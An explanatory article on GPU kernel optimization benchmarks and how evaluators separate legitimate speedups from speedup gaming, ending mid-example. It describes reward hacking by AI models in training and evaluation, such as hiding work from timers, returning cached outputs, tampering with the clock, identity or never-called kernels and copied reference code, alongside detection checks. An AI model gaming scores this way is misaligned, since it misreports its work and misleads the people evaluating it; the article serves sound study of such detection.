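# Where legitimate code optimization ends and speedup gaming begins

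## What a speedup claim measures

*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (Hari, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming task whose correct output is always zero. A program can pass the test by writing zeros and skipping the large matrix multiplication in the original code. Careful readers would disagree about whether that program is a valid optimization or gaming. Its output is right for every input, but the task's author wanted a fast matrix multiplication and the program contains none.

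Developers train and test AI models on tasks of this kind. The model receives working code, rewrites it to run faster, and is scored on the measured speedup. Many of the tasks involve GPU kernels. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that performs thousands of simple calculations at once, and a kernel is a function that runs on it, such as one that multiplies two matrices. Training or running an AI model means executing many kernels in sequence, so faster kernels reduce spending on hardware and electricity. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), by the AI evaluation organization METR, roughly estimates that optimized kernels save at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year worldwide.

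A speedup is a ratio of two running times:

speedup = baseline time ÷ candidate time

The candidate is the new code, and the baseline is the implementation the tester compares it with. If the baseline takes 2 milliseconds and the candidate takes 1, the speedup is 2×. A speedup below 1× means the candidate is slower. Besides the quality of the candidate, the speedup depends on four choices: the function the code must preserve, the inputs the tester runs it on, the baseline, and the machine.

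### Kernels, compilers and vendor libraries

The usual baseline is PyTorch, a software library in which researchers write a neural network as a series of operations, such as multiplying matrices, adding a vector or setting negative values to zero. In eager mode, the default, PyTorch runs these operations one at a time. A typical operation launches a kernel that fetches its inputs from the GPU's large, slow main memory, does the calculation and writes the result back. The next kernel then has to fetch that result. Each launch also adds a small fixed overhead. An engineer can avoid much of this memory traffic and overhead by fusion, which means doing several operations in one kernel while the data is still in the GPU's small, fast memory. *KernelBench*, a post from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence lab, gives an example in which the original code multiplies two matrices, halves the result, sums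 it along one dimension and scales the sum. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a single kernel for all four steps, and it ran about three times as fast as PyTorch.

PyTorch also has a built-in compiler, torch.compile, which does this kind of work automatically. It examines the operations as a whole before running them, applies rules to fuse them, and generates kernels for the result. Some of its settings add CUDA Graphs, an NVIDIA feature that records a sequence of kernel launches and replays it with little work for the CPU.

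For the heaviest operations, PyTorch uses vendor libraries, which are collections of expert-tuned routines from the chip maker. NVIDIA's cuBLAS covers matrix operations, and its cuDNN covers neural network operations such as convolutions. *Correct First, Fast Second* (2026) points out that an eager baseline therefore already contains highly tuned kernels. So eager mode is hard to beat on one large matrix multiplication, but much easier to beat on a chain of small operations, where time is wasted between kernels. METR's description of the tasks' starting code as naive PyTorch is also accurate, because METR was judging the tasks as wholes.

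Two correct kernels rarely give identical outputs. Computers store fractions with a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. The harness, the program that runs, checks and times a submission, therefore accepts outputs that differ from the expected ones by no more than a set amount, called the tolerance.

### KernelBench

Most of the disputed cases come from one benchmark or its descendants. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, assembled 250 PyTorch problems in three levels. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication. Level 2 has 100 short sequences that a programmer could fuse, such as a convolution followed by two simpler steps, and Level 3 has 50 complete network architectures. Each problem comes with a reference implementation, the code that defines what the faster version must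 compute. For a Level 1 problem it can be as short as this:

```
class Model(nn.Module):
    def forward(self, A, B):
        return torch.matmul(A, B)
```

A second function in the file generates random inputs of a fixed shape, such as a matrix with 256 rows and 131,072 columns. The AI model returns a new class with the same behavior. The harness runs both versions on five sets of random inputs and compares the outputs, with an absolute and a relative tolerance of 0.01. It then runs each version three times to warm up the GPU and measures the mean time of 100 more runs.

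The benchmark's headline number is fast_p, the share of problems for which the new code is both correct and more than p times as fast as the baseline:

fast_p = (problems with a correct answer and a speedup above p) ÷ (all problems)

Suppose a model attempts ten problems and gets six right, with speedups of 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 2.5 and 4. Its fast_0 is 60%, which is its rate of correct answers, its fast_1 is 40% and its fast_2 is 20%. Because fast_1 counts a 1.01× speedup and a 100× speedup equally, a single absurd result cannot distort it much. Such a result can distort an average speedup more, and the meaning of the average also depends on how the evaluator treats failures. METR substituted the reference code whenever every attempt was slower, so its average could never fall below 1×. Hari and colleagues counted slowdowns at their measured value and reported 0.40× for one weak agent.

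In KernelBench, the reference implementation is also the baseline. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from NVIDIA, uses the reference as a readable specification and measures progress from a separate, already optimized program.

### How the four choices move the number

The tolerance and the test inputs determine what "the same function" means in practice. Stanford Scaling Intelligence called its 0.01 threshold generous and chose it to allow lower precision and different algorithms. It also deliberately limited the correctness check to the given shapes, because the project aimed to produce specialized kernels cheaply. In a trial with 100 generated kernels, Ouyang and colleagues found none that passed on some inputs and failed on others, even when they raised the number of inputs from five to 100. Passing the test is still only evidence that a kernel preserves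 the function, because more inputs of the same kind do not expose every fault. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports a kernel that KernelBench graded as correct although its parallel threads read one another's results without the necessary safeguard, and traces the error to a single line.

Input size also affects the timing. In the first release of KernelBench, a problem using ReLU, an operation that sets negative values to zero, ran in 0.013 milliseconds. When a run is that short, the fixed time needed to launch a kernel can obscure the difference between a good kernel and a poor one. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision that also fixed some faulty problems, enlarged the input so that the same operation took 6.97 milliseconds.

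Whether a kernel counts as a speedup can depend on the baseline. On Level 1, Ouyang and colleagues found that the same kernels from DeepSeek R1 beat eager mode on 12% of problems and torch.compile on 38%. The compiler must therefore have been slower than eager mode on at least 26 of the 100 problems, even though it is meant to be faster. The researchers attribute this to a runtime overhead that is significant for small kernels. The result also depends on how torch.compile is configured. Across five configurations, R1's kernels won on between 28% and 52% of Level 2 problems.

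In other measurements, torch.compile is faster than eager mode. *KernelOPT* (2026) reports average speedups of 1.22× on Level 1, 1.56× on Level 2 and 1.43× on Level 3. On a Level 2 problem where torch.compile achieves the 1.56× average, a new kernel that runs 1.5 times as fast as eager mode scores 1.5 ÷ 1.56, or 0.96×, against torch.compile and counts as a slowdown.

Changing the machine has a similar effect. R1's Level 2 kernels beat eager mode on 36% of problems on an NVIDIA L40S and on 47% on an NVIDIA A10G. Expert-written kernels are affected too. Ouyang and colleagues note that FlashAttention-2's hardware utilization fell 47% from one generation of NVIDIA's data-center GPUs to the next.

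Changing two of these choices at once can turn a measured speedup into a slowdown. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) reports an overall speedup of 1.43× for GPT-5.5 under the standard protocol. The figure drops to 0.88× when the correctness checks are stricter and PyTorch can use TF32, a faster but slightly less precise mode of NVIDIA's matrix hardware.

### The speed-of-light bound

One yardstick does not depend on anyone's choice of baseline. A GPU can perform only so many arithmetic operations per second and move only so many bytes per second between its main memory and its processors. If both activities overlap perfectly, the slower of the two sets the shortest possible running time. Engineers call this the speed-of-light bound:

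shortest time = the larger of (operations ÷ peak operations per second) and (bytes ÷ memory bandwidth)

Stanford Scaling Intelligence works through the example of multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices on an NVIDIA H100 in BF16, a format that takes 2 bytes per number. The product has 4096² entries, and each needs 4096 multiplications and about as many additions, for a total of 2 × 4096³, or roughly 137 billion operations (137 GFLOP). The H100's peak rate for this format is about 990 trillion operations per second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. The kernel must also read two matrices and write one, which moves 3 × 4096² × 2 bytes, or about 96 MB. At 3.35 trillion bytes per second, that takes about 0.029 milliseconds. Because the arithmetic takes longer than the memory traffic, it sets the limit, and no kernel that actually performs this multiplication at that precision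 can finish in under 0.138 milliseconds.

The same arithmetic shows how much time fusion can save. If the next step is ReLU on the product, a separate kernel would have to read 4096² numbers and write them back, moving about 67 million bytes. That would take at least 0.020 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent on memory traffic. Two perfect kernels would thus take about 0.158 milliseconds and one perfect fused kernel 0.138, a speedup of about 1.14×. If someone reports 3× for fusing these two steps, either the baseline kernels were far from perfect or the new kernel skips some of the work.

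The bound assumes perfect use of the hardware, so legitimate kernels usually take much longer. It also depends on the number format, so a kernel that computes in 16-bit numbers can legitimately run faster than a bound that assumes 32-bit ones. Hari and colleagues therefore calculate a bound for 16-bit arithmetic and flag any kernel whose runtime is more than 10% below it.

A more serious limit is that the calculation is based on the work in the reference code, which may not all be needed to get the answer. The tool that Lin and colleagues use derives its bounds from the shapes of the inputs and not their values, so the bounds don't account for shortcuts that depend on the values. The program that writes zeros would finish in far less time than the bound for its matrix multiplication and still return the right output every time. Hari and colleagues concede that it "can be argued to be a valid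 optimization", yet they dropped the problem from their tests. A time below the bound proves that the candidate skipped some of the reference code's work, but a person still has to decide whether skipping it was legitimate.

### Clear cheating and contested cases

Some submissions are clear cases of gaming, with reported speedups that no user of the code would see. Lin and colleagues sort the exploits they observed into three families. Some hide work from the timer, for example by running it on a parallel track that the timer does not cover. Others store an answer during the correctness check and return it during the timed runs. The third family tampers with the test environment, for example by replacing the function that reads the clock. They flagged 14.5% of their agents' submissions for reward hacking, the general term for exploiting a scoring method without doing the task. *Towards Robust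 Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) documents fake speedups of 50× to 120× on KernelBench. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), some early runs exceeded 1000× because a kernel could return stored outputs after its first iteration.

In the contested cases, by contrast, the code does its work while the clock is running, and its outputs pass a check that nobody has tampered with. The AI model may have called cuBLAS where the task's author hoped for a new kernel, or deleted operations that had no effect on the output. It may have used reduced precision, written code that works only at the tested sizes, or beaten a baseline that no engineer would deploy. Evaluators disagree on such cases. Stanford Scaling Intelligence lists calls to cuBLAS among its examples of reward hacking, while the harness of Lin and colleagues accepts submissions built on cuBLAS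 and cuDNN. Lin and colleagues list reduced precision among the exploits but permit it where the data types match and the outputs meet tight tolerances.

These classifications affect published results. Hari and colleagues calculate that their reported speedups would have been up to 1.9 times as high without filtering. Their filter removed both kernels that skipped the intended computation and submissions that only called PyTorch's existing library routines. An evaluator who accepts library calls would therefore calculate a smaller correction from the same data.

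From here on, "speedup gaming" means raising the measured speedup without delivering the improvement that the task's author wanted to obtain or measure. The code alone is rarely enough to tell whether this has happened, but three questions about its setting help.

The task contract is everything the task text states about what may change, what must stay the same and which methods the model may use. Parts of the contract can conflict. KernelBench's original prompt tells the model that it writes custom kernels to replace PyTorch operators, but then gives it complete freedom to choose which operators to replace.

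The same submission can serve one evaluator's purpose and fail another's. METR ran its tests to find out how far AI systems can automate AI research. Ouyang and colleagues hoped, among other things, for open-source alternatives to the closed kernels in vendor libraries. A company with a large computing bill may only want to reduce it.

The value of a speedup also depends on where the code will run and for how long. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) points out that measurements on an isolated kernel often track the ones that matter in deployment but are not equivalent to them. METR judges that fixed input shapes represent some real uses and not others. It also estimated that having o3-mini optimize a KernelBench task pays for itself only after an average of 27 hours of computing on an H100.

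## Calling a vendor library instead of writing a kernel

Suppose a task's reference implementation multiplies two matrices, adds a vector called the bias and applies ReLU:

```
def forward(self, x):
    y = torch.matmul(x, self.weight)
    y = y + self.bias
    return torch.relu(y)
```

An AI model returns the version below. It wrote `bias_relu` itself, as a kernel that adds the bias and applies ReLU in a single pass.

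```
def forward(self, x):
    y = torch.matmul(x, self.weight)   # PyTorch passes this to cuBLAS
    return bias_relu(y, self.bias)     # custom kernel
```

The submission still calls cuBLAS through PyTorch for the multiplication, as the reference does, and changes only the two shorter steps after it. For the 4096 × 4096 BF16 matrices and H100 in the earlier calculation, the multiplication takes at least 0.138 milliseconds and each separate pass over the result at least 0.020. At these minimum times, the reference would take 0.178 milliseconds and the submission 0.158, a speedup of 1.13×. A single kernel that did all three steps could take as little as 0.138 milliseconds, a speedup of 1.29×.

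Anyone who runs the code gets the 1.13× speedup. But cuBLAS accounts for 87% of the submission's running time, and evaluators disagree about whether a model that relies so heavily on a library has done the task.

### Three benchmarks' rules

The original KernelBench prompt seems to allow this submission. In it, Ouyang and colleagues tell the model that it may "replace some operators with custom CUDA kernels and leave others unchanged", which is what it did. (CUDA is NVIDIA's language for GPU code.) The prompt has no rule on vendor libraries, and the paper permits any programming library, such as CUTLASS, NVIDIA's collection of building blocks for matrix kernels. When they announced the benchmark, however, they described the task as replacing PyTorch layers with "custom implementations", and the submission has no custom implementation of the multiplication.

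Letting a model leave operators unchanged makes the least sense on Level 1, because each problem there has only one operator, and a model that leaves it unchanged returns the reference implementation.

In KernelBench v0.1, Stanford Scaling Intelligence objects to PyTorch or cuBLAS calls in place of raw CUDA because they "sidestep the challenge entirely". Its list of reward hacks also includes a model that writes a CUDA kernel and never calls it. The submission fits neither entry well because it leaves the main step to cuBLAS but also contains a real kernel that runs and saves time. The post has no rule for such mixtures and advises evaluators to inspect high-scoring outputs by hand.

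Lin and colleagues accept library calls in SOL-ExecBench, so the submission is valid there. They had agents build the scoring baselines with PyTorch and standard Python packages, which already call vendor libraries. Allowing library calls therefore has little downside, since a bare cuBLAS call would roughly tie with the baseline.

Similarly, a KernelBench submission that merely repeats the reference's cuBLAS call runs at about 1.0×, so plain library calls do little to inflate an average speedup. They do inflate fast_0, the share of correct answers, and some also count toward fast_1 by chance. Ouyang and colleagues report that the standard deviation of their timings stayed below 3% of the mean, but a copy of the reference that happens to measure 1.001× still counts as faster.

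### Fast programs and informative tests

An engineer who needs a fast model should call the best routine available, whoever wrote it. Handwritten replacements for single operations are often slower or incorrect. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on writing kernels in Triton, a Python-like language for GPU code. On Level 1, which covers single operations, only 19.5% of GPT-5's answers and 15.5% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's were both correct and faster than eager mode. An engineer who replaced every library call with kernels like these would usually have ended up with a slower or broken program.

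A handwritten matrix multiplication that runs at 0.8× shows an evaluator of kernel writing that the model can write a respectable kernel. A cuBLAS call that runs at 1.0× gets a higher score, even though it shows only that the model knows which function to call. Ouyang and colleagues similarly argue that, in training, reaching even a fraction of PyTorch's speed is worth rewarding because its kernels are so well tuned.

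Being able to write kernels also matters in practice when no library routine exists yet. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of FlashAttention, a fast kernel for the central operation of the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models. FlashAttention appeared in 2022, five years after the Transformer, and a version for NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs took until two years after their release.

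A human AI researcher would call a good library routine without hesitation if one existed. An evaluator measuring the automation of AI research, as METR was, therefore has reason to give credit for the call, even on a benchmark whose designers wanted new kernels.

### Why training projects ban library calls

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a model this way on 180 KernelBench problems from Levels 1 and 2. A wrong answer scored zero, and a correct one scored

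score = 0.3 + speedup

Under this formula, a copy of the reference runs at 1.0× and scores 1.3, while a correct handwritten kernel at half the reference's speed scores 0.8. Copying is also far easier, so a weak model finds it first.

The training method makes this worse because it scores each answer relative to all the answers for the same problem, subtracting their average score and dividing by their standard deviation. If 15 of 16 answers fail and one copies the reference, the copy scores nearly four standard deviations above the average. Training then strongly reinforces copying, even though the copy is no faster than the code the model received. Baronio and colleagues found that a small, 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 often copied the PyTorch code, inherited the reference's method, or wrapped a faulty kernel in a `try` block that fell back to PyTorch.

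They responded with blunt text rules. An answer scored zero if it contained `try`, `except`, `pass`, or either `torch.nn` or `torch.nn.functional`, the parts of PyTorch that hold ready-made layers and operations. They also switched to a stronger starting model, QwQ-32B, which could produce enough correct kernels to learn from. On Level 2, however, the model fused only simple operations such as ReLU and left the compute-heavy convolutions in PyTorch. The researchers counted this as reward hacking too, and began giving zero to any answer that contained a PyTorch functional operator.

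The submission at the start of this section shows the same pattern. It would have earned 1.43 (0.3 + 1.13) before the extension and nothing after it. It is less certain that the program would have caught it, because the paper's appendix describes a search for `torch.nn` and `torch.nn.functional`, and `torch.matmul` contains neither. The search would also miss a cuBLAS call in the C++ part of a submission, although the prompt asks for raw CUDA kernels.

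With these rules in place, the trained model solved 82% of 100 test problems, compared with 56% for QwQ-32B. Its mean speedup over eager mode rose from 0.53× to 1.10×. Baronio and colleagues give no hacking rates, so one cannot tell how much of the gain came from the ban rather than the rest of the method. One of their examples shows how a ban can lead a model to write a faster kernel. For a problem with a three-dimensional convolution followed by three lightweight operations, the model wrote the convolution itself. Its first version ran at 1.06×, its third at 0.61× and its seventh at 1.93×. If the rules had let it keep PyTorch's convolution, it would have had little reason to work through the slow versions.

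### Decorative kernels

Banning answers without a custom kernel creates an incentive to add a kernel that does nothing useful. In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026) describe six types of hack they saw while training GPT-5 to write Triton code at the company Makora.

Their "baseline kernel" is the plain case, in which the answer calls the reference's own operator and offers no kernel of its own. An "identity kernel" adds a custom kernel that copies the finished result. For the task above it could look like this:

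```
def forward(self, x):
    y = torch.relu(torch.matmul(x, self.weight) + self.bias)
    return copy_kernel(y)   # returns y unchanged
```

A "no-op kernel" does arithmetic that cannot change the values, such as adding zero or multiplying by one. In the other types, the program discards the kernel's output, puts the kernel in a branch that never executes, or defines a kernel and never calls it.

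An identity kernel makes the program slower, because copying the 4096 × 4096 result adds at least 0.020 milliseconds to the 0.178 that the reference needs. Its only advantage is that it can satisfy a check for custom kernels. It is therefore a bad sign even on a benchmark that allows library calls, where the same call without the copy would be acceptable and faster.

The first submission, by contrast, calls the library openly, so a reviewer can see `torch.matmul` in the code and decide whether the task contract permits it. Baronio and colleagues also asked the model to summarize its changes after each answer, and in that summary it can mention that the multiplication still runs in cuBLAS. At the other extreme, Lin and colleagues found submissions that stored precompiled machine code as encoded text and loaded it at runtime. A reviewer cannot tell from the source whose kernel such a program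 runs.

Code alone is weak evidence of an intention to deceive. A kernel that the program never calls may be a mistake. One of the fallbacks that Baronio and colleagues banned even printed a message saying that the custom ReLU had failed to compile and that the default would run instead. Such a fallback is sensible and honest in a deployed program, but in training it earns the model a reward for a kernel that does not work.

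Tehrani and colleagues use two checks. First, a program parses the submission to find its kernels, then follows references from the main class through every function they lead to. If it reaches no kernel, the reward is zero. This catches a kernel that is defined but never referenced. It misses an identity kernel, or a kernel in a branch that never executes, because the code still refers to the kernel by name. So they also have GPT-5 read the submission for known types of hack, with a separate label for new ones.

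Liu and colleagues run each program in both PyTorch's training mode and its evaluation mode, record every Triton kernel it launches, and mark the answer incorrect if it launches none in either mode. They test both modes because one model wrote a kernel for a normalization layer but never called it, and its code skipped the real computation in training mode, which is PyTorch's default.

Measurements by Liu and colleagues show that checking only whether code looks like a Triton kernel works poorly. The developers of AutoTriton, an earlier model, gave zero reward to code without the marker that declares a Triton kernel. Liu and colleagues still found hacks in about 10% of its Level 1 answers, including kernels that the program never called. The rate was 1.7% for their own 14-billion-parameter model, and its Level 2 rate fell from about 20% to about 3% during training.

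Training with the hacking check also improved legitimate results. When Liu and colleagues trained a smaller model without the check, its fast_1 on Level 2 stopped rising after about 50 steps, while the model trained with it kept improving. They scored both models with the check, so the gap does not come from rejecting hacks for only one of them.

Liu and colleagues criticize TritonRL, a 2025 training project, for relying on an imprecise language-model judge where running the code would give firmer evidence. But their own check would miss an identity kernel, which returns its input unchanged, because the kernel does run and the harness would record its launch. A judge can catch this case, so the two methods work better together than either does alone.

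Tehrani and colleagues do not report how often each type of hack occurred, or what happens without their checks. With the checks, training raised GPT-5's rate of correct answers from 43.7% to 77.0%, but the geometric mean of its speedups over torch.compile was 0.81×, so the compiler was still faster on a typical problem. A larger search system built around the trained model reached 2.12×, so training a model to write kernels can eventually give engineers faster code as well.

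### Kernels that replace too little

A kernel can perform part of the required computation and still barely affect the total runtime. Liu and colleagues examined one answer in which the model wrote a kernel for a summation and left everything else in PyTorch. The kernel took 0.014% of the GPU time. Even if the summation had originally taken ten times as long, removing it entirely would have saved less than 0.2%.

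Liu and colleagues call using a vendor library in place of a written kernel "lazy optimization" and treat it separately from hacking. Such an answer is correct and breaks no rule, but a model that gives many of them looks better than it is. On Level 2, 30.6% of AutoTriton's answers ran faster than eager mode, but only 9.2% were more than 1.2 times as fast.

Instead of banning library calls, Liu and colleagues pay the model for the share of running time that its own kernels cover. A correct answer earns

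reward = 1 + speedup + (time in the model's own kernels ÷ total GPU time)

with the speedup capped at 3. They also discard from training every answer whose share is below 30%, and keep every answer at 40% or above. Between those values, the chance of keeping an answer rises with its share.

In the first submission, the custom kernel takes 0.020 of 0.158 milliseconds, or 13%. The reward would be 1 + 1.13 + 0.13 = 2.26, but the filter would discard the answer. Suppose the model instead writes one kernel for all three steps, and it takes 0.200 milliseconds. That program is slower than the reference, at 0.89×, but its reward is 1 + 0.89 + 1 = 2.89 and it passes the filter. For speedups near 1×, the speedup term therefore does not dominate the reward, although Liu and colleagues argue that it does because the share can never exceed 1. Favoring the slower program may be worthwhile in training,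 where a slow complete kernel can lead to a fast one, but the reward would be a poor guide for choosing which program to deploy.

The verdict also depends on the size of the matrices. If the two inputs were 4096 × 256 and 256 × 4096, the multiplication would take about 0.011 milliseconds, while the pass for bias and ReLU would still take 0.020 milliseconds. The same code would then spend 64% of its time in the custom kernel, pass the filter and reach a speedup of 1.64×. This is a strength of the method, because fusing bias and ReLU is a substantial improvement when they take longer than the multiplication.

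The example that Liu and colleagues present as good work also keeps a library call, so Baronio and colleagues would have given it zero. The model's own kernels took 86.15% of the GPU time, and a convolution stayed in PyTorch. The researchers had seen the model try to write the convolution in Triton during training, but cuDNN's version was too well tuned for a small model to match.

The share of answers with speedups above 1.2× rose substantially after the change, whereas a fix that only stabilized training had not raised the performance ceiling. Over all of its reinforcement learning, the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 5.6% to 20.0% on Level 2.

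### Choosing a better library routine

The fastest answer to the opening task may contain no new kernel. cuBLAS has an extended interface that can apply a bias and ReLU as part of the multiplication, before it writes the result to main memory. Programmers call such an added step an epilogue. A single call replaces all three steps and, with perfect hardware use, would finish in 0.138 milliseconds. That is a 1.29× speedup over the reference, compared with 1.13× for the version with a handwritten kernel.

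*StitchCUDA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts copied PyTorch code as hacking and cuBLAS epilogues as an advanced technique. The paper presents a system of AI agents that plan, write and test complete GPU programs. During training, a language model grades each answer from 1 to 5 on four points: avoiding hacking, using advanced CUDA techniques, the range of operations covered, and following the instructions. The grades raise or lower a reward based on speedup, and a 3 on every point leaves it unchanged. A major hack reduces the reward to zero.

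The two positions are consistent. Copying `torch.matmul` only gives the routine that the reference already used, whereas picking an epilogue requires noticing that the three steps belong together, finding a routine that covers them and supplying the data in the right layout. A benchmark for performance engineering should credit that work because it gives the user a faster program. But it doesn't show whether the model can write a kernel, which is what a kernel-writing benchmark is meant to test.

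Rules that use a custom kernel as a stand-in for effort can therefore reject the better program:

| Rules | cuBLAS multiplication plus a custom kernel for bias and ReLU | One cuBLAS call with an epilogue |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench prompt, Ouyang and colleagues | Allowed | Unclear, as it has no custom kernel |
| KernelBench v0.1, Stanford Scaling Intelligence | Unclear | Reward hacking |
| SOL-ExecBench, Lin and colleagues | Allowed | Allowed |
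| Baronio and colleagues | Zero under the stated rule | Contrary to the prompt, but the text search could miss it |
| Tehrani and colleagues | Passes the first check; the judge decides | Could pass the first check; the judge decides |
| Liu and colleagues | Correct, but too small a share of the time at this size | Incorrect, as no Triton kernel runs |
| Li and colleagues | Probably a modest grade for coverage | Credit for an advanced technique |

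The entry for Tehrani and colleagues reflects their analysis, which counts any function that comes through PyTorch's loader for C++ and CUDA code as a kernel, so a thin wrapper around cuBLAS could qualify.

### Full architectures

A ban on PyTorch operations is practical for a problem with one to six operations. Level 3 of KernelBench consists of complete networks, where a ban can hide a good optimization by turning a speedup into a slowdown. Suppose matrix multiplications take 80% of a network's time, and the model can halve the other 20% by fusion. If it keeps cuBLAS for the multiplications, the running time falls to 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 of the original, a speedup of 1.11×. If it must also write the multiplications, and its versions run at 0.8 times the speed of cuBLAS, the running time rises to 0.8 / 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.1 of the original, a speedup of only 0.91×.

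Some projects enforce a ban anyway. The documentation page *CodeChecker* describes a program that inspects generated code without running it. The program requires the code to define and launch a kernel, and it forbids the `forward` function, which computes the output, from calling PyTorch's compute functions. According to the page, this check is needed because the later test on real hardware does not detect such violations. Any check of this kind also has to account for operators, since in PyTorch `x @ w` performs the same multiplication as `torch.matmul(x, w)` without naming a function.

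Baronio and colleagues avoided the difficulty by training only on Levels 1 and 2. When Li and colleagues tested the resulting model on Level 3 tasks, it succeeded on 20%, no better than GPT-5.2. StitchCUDA's training gives credit for the range of operations covered and doesn't require all of them. It averaged a 1.5× speedup over eager mode on Level 3 tasks, 1.72 times the speedup of an earlier multi-agent system. StitchCUDA also plans and profiles the whole program, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from its more lenient rule on libraries.

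A task author can name the operations that the model must write itself and allow libraries for the rest, instead of allowing or banning all library calls. In a network with an unusual attention layer, for example, the author could require a new kernel for that layer and allow cuBLAS for the ordinary matrix multiplications. The evaluator would then time the new layer separately, because a large speedup there may barely change the running time of the whole network.

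## Removing computation the answer does not need

An AI model that calls a better library routine still does all the arithmetic in the reference implementation. It can sometimes save far more by noticing that part of the arithmetic has no effect on the answer. One of KernelBench's Level 1 problems has this reference:

```
def forward(self, A, B):
    return torch.diag(A) @ B
```

Here `A` is a list of N numbers and `B` is a matrix with N rows and M columns. The function `torch.diag` puts the numbers on the diagonal of an N × N matrix and fills the rest with zeros, and `@` multiplies that matrix by `B`. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, used reinforcement learning to train a model on KernelBench, and for this problem it returned:

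```
def forward(self, A, B):
    return A.unsqueeze(1) * B
```

This version turns `A` into a column and multiplies every entry in row i of `B` by the i-th number in `A`. It ran 64 times as fast as the reference on an NVIDIA A100.

### Why the diagonal rewrite is correct

The entry in row i and column j of a matrix product is a sum of N terms:

result[i, j] = diag(A)[i, 1] × B[1, j] + diag(A)[i, 2] × B[2, j] + … + diag(A)[i, N] × B[N, j]

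Row i of the diagonal matrix holds A[i] in position i and zeros everywhere else, so all the terms but one are zero. The remaining term is A[i] × B[i, j], which is what the rewrite computes. The only exceptions involve infinities and NaN, the error value "not a number". Computers evaluate zero times infinity as NaN, so in the reference one infinite entry in `B` turns the other entries in the same column of the output into NaN. The rewrite computes those entries normally, and few users would object to the difference.

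The reference does about 2 × N² × M operations and the rewrite does N × M. With N and M both 4096, that is 137 billion operations against 17 million. An A100 can do 19.5 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so the full multiplication takes at least 7.0 milliseconds. Memory traffic limits the rewrite, which has to read `B` and write the result. That is about 134 million bytes, which takes about 0.09 milliseconds at 1.5 trillion bytes per second. At these minimum times the speedup would be 79×, so 64× is plausible. That speedup depends on the reference running in full 32-bit precision. In the A100's faster TF32 mode, the multiplication could finish in 0.88 milliseconds, and the same rewrite would be only about 10 times as fast.

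The rewrite matches the reference's functionality exactly, as Li, Sun and colleagues' prompt requires. But the prompt also asks for an "improved CUDA kernel", and the rewrite is one line of PyTorch. An evaluator of kernel writing learns little from it, as with any library call.

*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* presents the same idea as an example of cheating. In that case the model did write a kernel, in which each thread multiplies four entries of a row by the same diagonal value, and it ran 51 times as fast as the reference. The paper objects that the reference fails to use broadcasting, PyTorch's method of stretching a column across a matrix. This is a good reason to discount the 51× speedup, because a competent programmer would not have written the slow version. But the kernel is correct, and it would benefit anyone whose program contains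 `torch.diag(A) @ B`.

Two neighboring problems multiply triangular matrices, in which all the entries on one side of the diagonal are zero. For two upper triangular matrices, the entry in row i and column j needs only the terms from position i to position j, so a kernel can skip about five-sixths of the multiplications. In the diagonal problem an operation in the code creates the zeros, but here they come from the inputs, so a kernel that relies on them gives wrong answers if a caller passes an ordinary matrix. The problem's title specifies triangular matrices, so the kernel may assume them, but a careful programmer would still document the assumption.

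### Running faster than the speed of light

The diagonal rewrite takes far less time than the reference's speed-of-light bound of 7.0 milliseconds, since a program 64 times as fast takes about 0.11 milliseconds. Stanford Scaling Intelligence advises that "something is wrong" if a kernel beats its bound, but an automatic filter based on this rule would reject this legitimate improvement.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge the problem in SOLAR, the tool that calculates the bounds for SOL-ExecBench. SOLAR runs the reference once to record its operators and the shapes of their inputs, translates each operator into a formula over array indices, and counts the arithmetic and memory traffic. Because it records only the shapes of the inputs, it can't account for constant propagation, which means computing in advance any result that never changes. The researchers add that it may also miss savings from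 structured or repeated data. A diagonal matrix is a simple example of structured data.

Such a kernel also breaks the benchmark's scoring formula:

score = (baseline − bound) ÷ ((candidate − bound) + (baseline − bound))

Matching the baseline earns 0.5 and reaching the bound earns 1. Suppose the baseline for the diagonal problem takes 8 milliseconds, the bound is 7.05 and the rewrite takes 0.11. The rewrite then scores 0.95 ÷ (−6.94 + 0.95), or −0.16, which is worse than the score of an endlessly slow program. Lin and colleagues therefore treat any time below the bound as a reason to review both the submission and the bound. In this case a reviewer should correct the bound, because the work the answer requires takes at least 0.09 milliseconds. By that standard, 0.11 is a good result and isn't suspicious.

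### A convolution that cannot affect the output

The highest speedup that Li, Sun and colleagues report on the A100 is 120×, on a Level 2 problem. In simplified form, its five steps are:

```
y = conv3d(x)                         # 3D convolution
y = group_norm(y)                     # group normalization
y = minimum(y, min_value)
y = clamp(y, min_value, max_value)
y = dropout(y)
```

(The paper's case study calls this task 38 and describes different operations, but the code and results match task 83.) The convolution slides small filters over a three-dimensional block of numbers, and group normalization rescales the result. These are the computationally heavy steps that a kernel writer would expect to optimize.

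The problem sets `min_value` to 0 and `max_value` to 1. The third step replaces each number with the smaller of that number and 0, so no positive numbers remain. The fourth step limits every number to the range from 0 to 1, which raises negative numbers to 0. Dropout, which during training sets random entries to zero and scales up the others, leaves zeros unchanged. The output is therefore all zeros for any inputs and weights, as long as the intermediate numbers stay finite.

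The model's program skips the five steps and returns zeros. It decides whether to do so when a user creates the layer:

```
self.use_optimized_path = (min_value == 0.0)
```

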